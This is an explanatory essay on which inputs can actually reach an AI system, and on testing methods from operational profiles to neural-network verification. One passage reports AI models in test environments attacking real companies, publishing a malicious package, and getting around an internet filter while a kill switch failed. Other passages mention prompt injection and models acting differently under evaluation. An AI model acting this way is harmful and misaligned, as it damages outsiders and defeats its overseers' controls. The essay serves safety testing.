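# Reachable and Unreachable Inputs in AI Safety Testing and Red Teaming

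## Possible inputs, reachable inputs and four ways to test them

Safety testing of an AI system means giving it inputs and checking whether its behaviour breaks a rule set by its developer or someone else. The tester first has to decide whether to look for failures on any input the system could accept, or only on inputs it will receive once people are using it. This choice affects how much testing costs and, even more, what anyone can conclude when the tests find nothing wrong.

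### What counts as an input

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The message a user types is often a small part of the input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a conversation, made up of a list of messages that each have a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's earlier replies are included as assistant messages. Tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search or a database lookup. Any of these messages can include images or audio as well as text.

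Tool messages matter most for agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. When an agent calls a tool, the surrounding software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model ends its turn. Later steps can therefore depend on material that was not in the conversation when the user sent their message. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that open files, run searches and write notes for themselves. The file contents, search results and notes can all become input later. A tester who varies only the user's message leaves most of this input untested.

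A customer-service agent for an online shop, for example, reads the emails sent to the shop's support address. For each new email, the shop's software builds a conversation from the shop's standing instructions, the earlier emails in the thread and the new one. The agent can look up an order, open the courier's tracking page, send a reply and issue a refund. Its input therefore includes text from the shop, the customer, the order database and the courier's website, and the shop controls only some of that text.

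### Why nobody can test everything

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), so 100,000 is a fair round number. A prompt of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, then has 100,000 options at each of 100 positions:

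100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

That count covers only prompts of a single, short length. Different token sequences can spell the same text, so the number of different texts is lower, but still far too large to test them all. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 10^12 a year, according to the United Nations University in *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A tester working at that rate for a billion years would get through about 10^21 prompts.

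Nearly all of the 10^500 prompts are gibberish, but even without the gibberish there would be too many to test. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 sensible prompts would remain. Gibberish can also reach the model, because most current open models have tokenizers that work on bytes or fall back to them, and these can encode almost any string a person can type. Running each prompt once would not be enough either, because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer today and an unsafe one tomorrow.

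Conventional software has the same problem on a smaller scale. One of the seven testing principles in the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) is that testing everything is not feasible except in trivial cases, so testers should concentrate their effort where the risk is. This is sound advice, but following it requires knowing where the risk is.

### Four sets of inputs

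The inputs to the email agent fall into four sets, some of which lie inside others.

| Set | What belongs to it | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Anything the system's interface would accept, whether or not anyone will ever send it | A conversation whose developer message puts the agent in charge of a power station |
| Reachable | Anything that can arrive in a stated deployment, given its users, attackers, tools and surrounding software | An email in Finnish about an order that is missing from the database |
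| Reachable by an attacker | Reachable inputs that a hostile person can bring about | An email with invisible text telling the agent to refund every order |
| Common in ordinary use | Reachable inputs that arrive often | A customer asking where a parcel is |

An unreachable input is a possible input that cannot arrive in the stated deployment. The power-station conversation is one example. A subtler one is a conversation with a forged assistant message in which the agent appears to have already promised the customer a refund. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages the model never wrote, so the forged conversation is possible. But a customer can only send email, and the shop's software writes everything around it. The forgery is unreachable as long as the shop keeps its access key secret and its software never puts email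 text under the wrong role. These assumptions can fail when the shop adds a tool or changes its software.

Reachability is thus a property of a deployment, not of a model on its own. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, the product built on it, and the wider system of monitoring, staff and users around the product. If the shop's model were used in a maths tutor for children, it would accept the same inputs as before, but the inputs that could reach it would be almost entirely different.

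All common inputs are reachable, and all reachable inputs are possible. The attacker's set also lies inside the reachable set, but it only partly overlaps the common set. An attacker can ask where a parcel is, as any customer can, but probably cannot write the shop's order records, which regularly appear in ordinary inputs. The extent of the attacker's set depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack the system and with what access, knowledge and effort. An attacker who can edit the courier's tracking page can produce more inputs than one who can only send email.

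Hostile inputs of this kind already circulate. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign whose emails carried a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) reports a check of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Some of the instructions were aimed at customer-support agents. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should by default ignore instructions that arrive in tool results, but it still receives the text, so the text belongs in the reachable set.

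A rate of one in 100,000 might be negligible for accidents. The deployment distribution, which is how often each reachable input occurs in actual use, is a reasonable guide to how much harm accidents will do, because a failure that needs a one-in-a-million email will rarely happen. It is a poor guide to attacks, because someone who discovers that a particular odd email produces a refund will send it again, so that email will no longer be rare.

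### The dilemma

Testers who cover all possible inputs spend effort on failures that never happen. The shop could pay an engineer for a month to make the agent behave well in conversations that no customer can create. Testing only the inputs that seem reachable takes less work, but it relies on someone's judgement about which inputs can arrive, and that judgement may be wrong.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described an early form of this problem in hardware. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he writes that his university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform almost none of them in its working life. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra called it simple-minded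 to require only that those few be correct. Nobody knows in advance which multiplications they will be, and a programmer who writes "the product of a and b" without knowing the values relies on the circuit being right for all of them. Testing a sample does not solve the problem, because it can miss whole classes of critical cases.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. Hardware that does a billion multiplications a second could now test all 2^54 products in about seven months, but no conceivable speed-up would make it possible to test a meaningful fraction of 10^500 inputs. Dijkstra also wanted the right product for every pair of numbers, whereas few people would insist that a shop's email agent behave well if put in charge of a power station. But the point about ignorance still applies, because the shop does not know which emails will come and any list of expected ones is a guess.

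Researchers who test language models see problems on both sides of the dilemma. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) objects that many safety evaluations need extreme and unrealistic situations to make a model misbehave. Wang and colleagues want testers to prioritize realistic threat models. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) disputes the assumption that results on test data set an upper limit on the risk in use. Its examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, and a chatbot with a group of real users who write mostly in toxic language, which the test set barely contains. Giving snow or abuse too little weight in testing has much the same effect as declaring it unreachable.

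A set of tests can be too strange and too narrow at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make both complaints about evaluations used across the industry. They say these evaluations may miss much of the breadth of real use and often draw on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

### Four methods and the questions they answer

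Testers have four main ways of working on one side of the boundary or the other.

- Reachability analysis works out, by proof or by analysis of a program's code, which inputs, states or outputs can occur. Its question is whether a given thing can ever happen.
- Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watches for faults. Its question is whether anything breaks on inputs that nobody thought to write down.
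- Adversarial search chooses each test input so as to make failure more likely, using feedback from earlier attempts. Its question is whether somebody who is trying to make the system fail can succeed.
- Testing with realistic use gives the system inputs like the ones its users send, for instance by replaying past conversations with a new model. Its question is how often the system will fail in ordinary use.

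For the email agent, a reachability analysis might show that no path through the shop's software puts a customer's words into a developer message. Dijkstra dealt with the multiplier problem in much the same way, by reasoning from the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. A fuzzer would send thousands of malformed emails with broken encodings and incomplete HTML. An adversarial search would start with one email asking for an undeserved refund and keep rewriting it based on the agent's replies. A realistic-use test would take last month's emails and check how a new version of the agent handles them.

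Adversarial search overlaps with red teaming, the broader name for deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system misbehave. Both need a different kind of test set from ordinary evaluation. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, says that a standard evaluation set should reflect the data the product will receive, while an adversarial set should consist of inputs that could bring out bad behaviour, including edge cases and unusual inputs. It advises testers to begin with examples that are meant to cause a violation but are as close as possible to real use, partly because safety features are likely to catch the crudest abuse.

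A tester cannot use the results from one kind of set to estimate the results from the other. Suppose that 30 out of 100 hostile emails trick the agent into a refund. The shop cannot infer that 30% of its incoming mail will do the same, because the tester picked those 100 for their chance of working. If 10,000 ordinary emails produce no bad refund, the shop still cannot conclude that the agent resists fraud, since perhaps none of the senders attempted it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) accordingly presents replaying conversations as a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement.

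### Cost, blind spots and false reassurance

Methods that answer different questions are hard to rank, but all of them can be compared on three measures. The first is the computing time and staff time they require, including the hours engineers spend on false alarms. OpenAI reports that tests with custom prompts take significantly more manual work, whereas replaying conversations needs a one-time investment in infrastructure and can then reuse material from deployment.

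A method's blind spots are the failures that a tester cannot find with it, even when using it correctly. For example, replaying last month's emails cannot show the shop a trick that somebody will invent next month.

False reassurance is confidence that a test result creates but does not justify. A blind spot leads to it only when people forget the blind spot exists, for example when they report that the agent "passed safety testing" without mentioning that nobody tested it with hostile email. False reassurance can also arise on inputs the test covered. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and then behave differently, so the email agent could refuse a suspicious refund request in the test and grant the same request from a real customer.

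## How the set of reachable inputs is defined, and how it changes

Calling an input unreachable is a prediction about users, attackers and software. Several professions have standard ways to record such predictions, and some of the predictions have failed in well-documented cases.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

Software engineers use the operational profile, a list of the operations a system performs and the probability of each. John Musa developed it at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described it in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). He built the profile in steps, identifying the types of customer, then the types of user, the modes the system runs in, the functions people need in each mode and, last, the operations that provide those functions. For the shop's email agent, the profile might put parcel enquiries at 60% of emails, refund requests at 15% and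 complaints about the courier at 5%. Testers then draw their test cases in roughly the same proportions, so the most common operations get the most testing.

An operational profile is an estimate of the deployment distribution, usually based on records from an earlier version or on the marketing department's expectations. Anything left out of the profile gets a probability of zero. The entries are also coarse. For example, "refund request" covers both honest complaints and attempted fraud, and the agent may handle one well and the other badly. Musa allowed for extra tests of rare operations whose failure would have severe consequences, but somebody has to think of those operations first.

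For self-driving vehicles, the boundary is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the driving system to work. The standard definition, in SAE International's J3016, covers geography, time of day, the environment, and road and traffic features. Whether a condition is inside the domain doesn't depend on how often it occurs. The manufacturer chooses the domain and can make it as narrow as dry motorways in daylight.

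Designing a driving system only for dry motorways limits what the manufacturer has to test, but it does not keep the car on dry motorways. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access roads, but that the car let the driver use it on this highway, which did not have controlled access. The board recommended that manufacturers add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

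Security specialists write threat models, which cover only intentional harm. The team building the product usually decides which attackers to include. The shop's team would surely include customers who want money they are not owed, and might well leave out a courier employee who can edit tracking pages. Such omissions are often reasonable, since no defence can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, but attackers may still use methods that the threat model leaves out.

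The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to assess the risks of the system's intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider cannot avoid assessing a use just by forbidding it in the manual, because it is foreseeable that people will ignore the manual.

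The duty does not cover misuse that nobody could reasonably foresee, and the Act sets no probability threshold for what counts as foreseeable. The provider judges this first, and market surveillance authorities can dispute its judgement. The shop's email agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to the shop.

In all four methods, the developer writes at least the first draft of which inputs count as reachable. The developer also pays for the testing, so a narrower definition saves it money. Any mistake in the definition carries over into later work. For example, a formal proof that a system is safe over a stated region of inputs gives no assurance about inputs outside that region.

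### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is probably the best-documented case of a change in the set of reachable inputs. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the rocket lost all guidance information, veered off course and broke up. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

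The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. It calculated with floating-point numbers, which can be very large, and in places converted them to 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. A number too large to convert caused an error, which stopped the system's computer unless the programmers had protected that conversion. Protection takes computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload target of 80% for this computer. The engineers therefore analysed every operation that could cause an error, found seven variables at risk in these conversions, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, in effect judging that oversized values were possible but unreachable.

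One of the three was the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The judgement about it was correct for Ariane 4, because that rocket's trajectory keeps the variable well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the variable passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

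The calculation that failed was part of a routine that aligns the unit on the launch pad, and it served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models the routine kept running after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the launch team to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it. The project kept it for commonality, and the board presumed this was because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

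The rocket carried a spare unit, but the designers had also assumed that hardware would fail at random, in which case it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the other. They had not planned for an error that would affect both. The spare had identical hardware and software, and it stopped about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the nozzles swung to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

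The project had several chances to find the error. Its partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The source code did not explain why those variables were unprotected, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to discover the assumption. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but they abandoned that plan in 1992 and used software stand-ins. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) stressed that the tests had not been representative enough.

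After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with the real trajectory. Lions judged that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem before the flight. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and reviewing the documents that justify design decisions as carefully as the code. It also recommended switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off, so that the dangerous calculation would not run in flight and nobody would have to work out which values could reach it.

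### The threat-model coverage gap

The Ariane engineers had considered the variable that failed, but a boundary can also be wrong because nobody considered what lay beyond it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) calls this the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the population that a threat model's writers had in mind and the population that ends up with the system. Gaikwad uses "threat model" broadly, to include the list of harms a benchmark covers.

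Gaikwad argues that automated red teaming does not make human red teamers dispensable, because a program cannot detect that a harm is missing from the list it searches, however thoroughly it searches. On benchmarks such as HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, automated attackers find more weaknesses than people do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts this but points out that the benchmark's developers fixed the list of harms beforehand. These developers mostly work in English and in a few countries, so their omissions follow a pattern.

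Gaikwad supports this with cases from two older fields. For roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that thieves had almost always exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and human procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Later in the 1990s, researchers showed that an attacker can recover a secret key by timing a device's calculations and break a system by provoking hardware errors. Gaikwad says these discoveries came from people whose background included subjects that cryptographers had ruled out of scope. That may overstate how far outside the field these people were, since they published at its conferences.

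In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

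The cryptographic case applies well to AI agents. Cryptographers examined the algorithm while thieves attacked the bank. A tester makes much the same mistake by sending harmful questions to a model on its own if customers will use it inside an email system that can issue refunds.

The medical cases fit less well. Regulators knew that they were excluding women, and researchers had documented the oximeter's error by 2005, so the people in charge needed the will to act more than they needed an outsider's view. Patients also don't choose their skin colour to defeat the device, whereas an attacker who learns that a model is weaker in Swahili can use a translation program to exploit that weakness.

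Gaikwad also tested for a gap directly, by giving 100 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests about copyright because the model could not write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba, whether or not it was willing to. For the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages.

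The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. An even smaller model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The 375 prompts are the same 75 requests translated five times, so they provide less information than 375 separate requests would. The significance test pools them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

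The experiment gives some support to the claim that omissions follow a pattern, but it does not test the more contentious claim that automation cannot find what the list lacks. A person thought of adding languages, and programs then translated the harms on the English list and graded the answers, which took about two hours on a single computer. Whether a current language model could itself propose the missing languages, or harms specific to one country, remains an empirical question. Gaikwad concedes that the thesis would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found such harms as often as evaluators native to those settings, but reports no such comparison.

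Developers might also wait for failures to appear in use and then repair them. Gaikwad grants that this works in part. Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that 79% of their attempts to get around GPT-4's safeguards succeeded. A drop to 9.3% would fit with developers having learned from such reports, although the two figures come from different models and different tests. But developers are less likely to learn of harms to Yoruba speakers from incident databases, which draw mostly on English-language news.

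### Test environments that were not sealed

When testers let an agent practise attacking computers, they depend on a boundary that keeps it from reaching real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models reached real computers. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026.

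Several smaller assumptions depended on a sealed network. Irregular gave one fictional company a name that matched a real website's domain. This would have been harmless on a closed network, but Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company and attacked it. In another exercise, a document instructed a fictional firm's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public Python package registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. It also ran them without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released models, which it says is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

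In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it cast doubt on this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Opus 4.7 had correctly recognized its target as a real company. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. The misconfiguration had created such exercises by accident.

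The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design in that test, so real systems were in the reachable set from the start.

OpenAI made a comparable assumption about training. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models was working on a search task with an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its justification for running the model, assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that the monitors would catch it if it found one, according to a company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions*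 (2026).

Monitoring held up better than the limits on access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents sandboxed environments as one layer of defence alongside model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

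The two companies' assumptions failed in different ways. Anthropic's models came across a connection that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's model found a way around a filter meant to stop it. An assumption about what a capable agent can reach must hold despite both people's mistakes and the agent's own attempts to complete its task.

### Five causes of change

Unreachable inputs become reachable for five main reasons, only some of which involve a decision that could prompt someone to recheck which inputs are reachable.

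| Cause | Example for the email agent | When someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new setting | A pharmacy adopts the agent, and customers ask it about doses | Before the pharmacy switches it on |
| New tools or data sources | The agent starts opening attachments | Before the feature goes live |
| New users and languages | A Brazilian website recommends the shop, and emails arrive in Portuguese | When the emails start to arrive, if anyone is watching |
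| Misconfiguration | A faulty update copies customers' words into the developer message | At any time, but only by testing the barrier itself |
| Release of model weights | Anyone can run the underlying model and invent its earlier replies | Before the release |

Reuse is risky because a good record in the old setting looks like evidence about the new one. Lions saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the guidance unit. Part of ESA's remedy was better communication, so that a component's makers learn how the rocket will use it and the rocket's designers learn how the component behaves when it fails. The pharmacy and the shop's developers would need to share the same kinds of information.

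New tools and data sources normally have a launch date, so they are easier to notice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise a model's safety reports if new integrations increase risk. But a new ability can enlarge the reachable set even when the list of tools stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. A model that works for many hours builds up a history of its own actions and their results that short tests never include.

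The set of reachable inputs can change without any decision by the developer, as new users arrive and existing users' habits drift. Misconfiguration is even harder to notice, because the documentation still describes the intended system. A review of the shop's design would correctly find that it keeps email text out of developer messages. Only a test on the running system would show that the barrier had failed. For instance, engineers could send an email containing a harmless marker phrase and check whether the phrase appears in the developer message.

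Releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, changes the set of reachable inputs more than any other cause does. Nearly every possible input is reachable for someone with the weights, because they can write every message in the conversation, including replies the model never gave. They can also remove the surrounding filters, retrain the model or alter its internal activations while it runs.

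The shop's installation would still accept only email from customers, but the shop would need to revise its threat model, because attackers could now practise on a private copy of the model for as long as they liked and send only the emails that had worked. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, but no announcement would prompt the shop to review its threat model. The developer can correct the copies it runs, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

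## Reachability analysis: proving which inputs and states can occur

Some claims about what can reach a system do not have to rest on judgement, because a tool can check them against the system itself. Engineers use reachability analysis to find out whether faulty code can run, whether a neural network's output can leave a safe range and, more recently, which texts a prompt can get out of a language model. A proof of this kind covers every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody thought of, but somebody has to specify the set and may do so wrongly.

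### Paths through a program

The shop's email agent runs inside ordinary software, much of which other people wrote. Suppose a security scanner reports a flaw in a library function that reads PDF files. The flaw matters to the shop only if an incoming email can make the software call that function.

To find out, an engineer can use a tool that builds a call graph, a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function it calls. The tool starts from the entry points, where outside input comes in, and follows the arrows until it reaches the faulty function or no arrows remain. The search can also run backwards. *FIKA* (2026) describes a tool that takes all of a project's public functions as entry points, reverses the arrows and traces paths back from each call to an outside library.

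Such filtering is attractive because scanners raise many false alarms. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites an audit in which 92% of the alerts from one type of scanning were false. Checking whether the program used the vulnerable functions removed 62% of those false alerts.

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether a given piece of code can run. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then calls a faulty function, which nothing else calls. The faulty function runs only if P finishes, so we could use a tool that was always right about reachability to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do that. Real computers have limited memory, so the problem is solvable for them in principle, but they have far too many memory states to search.

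Practical tools therefore simplify. A call graph usually ignores the conditions attached to a call, so it contains paths that no input can follow. For example, the shop's software might read PDFs only when a setting allows attachments, and that setting might be off. These false paths waste engineers' time. A missing arrow is worse, because it can hide a real path and lead the shop to leave a dangerous flaw in place.

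Arrows tend to be missing where a program decides which function to call while it is running. If the shop's software uses a table to look up the reader for each attachment, the line that makes the call does not name the PDF function. Joern, an open-source code analyser, missed a call of this type in one of the small test programs that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote.

They also checked Joern's call graphs against two real Python programs by running the programs and recording which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis found no path to 123 of the 134 functions, but 113 of those ran, including 86 in the project's own test script. In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Most of the missing calls went through stored values or had no visible call in the code, as when reading a property runs a function.

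A missing arrow cuts off everything beneath it. Restoring four arrows in asciinema made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Three of those arrows belonged to the command-line code, which stores a class for each subcommand and calls it later. The analysis had also marked five of the six security findings in the two programs as unreachable, although all five were in functions that ran.

These rates do not apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose two programs in which Joern's graph disagreed with one that people had built by hand. But other tools have the same problem. The researchers cite a study of 39 Python projects in which another tool's graphs contained only 49% of the calls observed in execution, and a study of 31 Java programs in which the median was 88%. The hand-built graphs, which took about ten hours per project, also lacked some observed calls.

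Failing to find a path therefore does not prove that none exists. *CAPE* (2026), which presents a system for ranking vulnerabilities, nevertheless classes a component as not exploitable when no path is found. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried adding a third answer, "unknown", for functions where the surrounding graph looked incomplete. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong answers in asciinema but none of the five security findings, because the missing arrows were several calls further up the call chain.

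If a call graph contains every possible call, the absence of a path to a piece of code proves that the code cannot run from the chosen entry points. This proof can still mislead if the entry points are wrong. For example, *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that looks for paths from test harnesses, but a harness may not reach the same code as a user. A path does not prove that a flaw is dangerous, because the data needed to trigger the flaw may be unable to travel along it.

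AI agents make call graphs less informative. The model picks its tools while running, so a cautious analysis has to draw an arrow from the model to every tool it can call. For the email agent, that graph would show that an email can lead to a refund, which the shop already knew, but not which emails do. Call-graph analysis is more useful for the software around the model.

### Dead code and deactivated code

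DO-178C, the guidance that authorities accept as a basis for approving aircraft software, distinguishes dead code from deactivated code. Dead code exists because of a development error. No requirement calls for it, and no operational configuration can execute it. The developer should remove it and then assess whether the removal requires new verification.

Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, but by design it either never runs or runs only in certain configurations. Examples are unused functions in a library and features that depend on a wiring pin or a software option. The developer may keep such code after showing, by analysis and testing, that it cannot run by accident. If an approved configuration uses the code, the developer must also test it in that configuration. Both types are usually discovered when someone has to explain why tests based on the requirements left part of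 the program unexecuted.

In the shop's software, a leftover loyalty-scheme function that nobody asked for would be dead code, and a PDF reader behind a switched-off setting would be deactivated code. The rules for aircraft do not bind the shop, but they suggest that it should delete the function and can keep the PDF reader if it tests the setting, including what happens to it after an update or a restart. Code can keep running after it has lost its purpose, as Ariane 501's alignment routine did.

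### Bounds for a neural network

Call graphs are of little use inside a neural network, because nearly every unit takes part in every calculation. The analysis depends instead on which values the units can take. A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have throughout the region. A verifier carries the whole region through the network layer by layer, rather than running the network on individual inputs as a tester would. At each layer, it computes a set that contains every value that can occur there.

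A simple example is a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and its output is their sum. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so the output is at most 2.

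This is correct but loose. The two hidden units cannot both be positive, because x − y and y − x have opposite signs, so the true maximum is 1, for instance at x = 1 and y = 0. Interval bounds miss this constraint because they treat each unit separately. The resulting range, 0 to 2, is an over-approximation, a set that contains everything reachable and some things that are not. Over-approximations are useful because if the larger set satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026). But the network can satisfy a property even when the larger set does not. For example, the output here never exceeds 1.5, but a bound of 2 is too loose to prove it.

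One remedy is to make the region smaller:

| Range of x (y from 0 to 1) | First unit at most | Second unit at most | Bound on output | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Restricting x to the range from 0 to 0.5 lowers the bound to 1.5, which is enough to prove the property in that range but not at other points, such as x = 0.7. The bound is also 1.5 when x is between 0.5 and 1, so the two calculations together prove the property for the whole square.

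A more precise bound takes more calculations. Cutting the range of x into n equal strips gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, so proving that the output is at most 1.1 takes ten strips, and no number of strips brings the bound down to exactly 1. The number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of inputs being cut.

A verifier can instead split on whether a ReLU is active. If x is at least y, the second unit is zero, and if x is less than y, the first unit is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases. Two cases are enough for the exact answer here, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases.

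It can also keep track of how units depend on the inputs. Write z for x − y, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) never rises above (−z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z cancels, and one calculation gives the exact maximum without splitting. Straight-line bounds like these are rarely exact for larger networks, so the best current tools combine them with splitting.

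### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early success was with a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together fit in 3 megabytes. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scored five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of tests can cover a continuous range of inputs.

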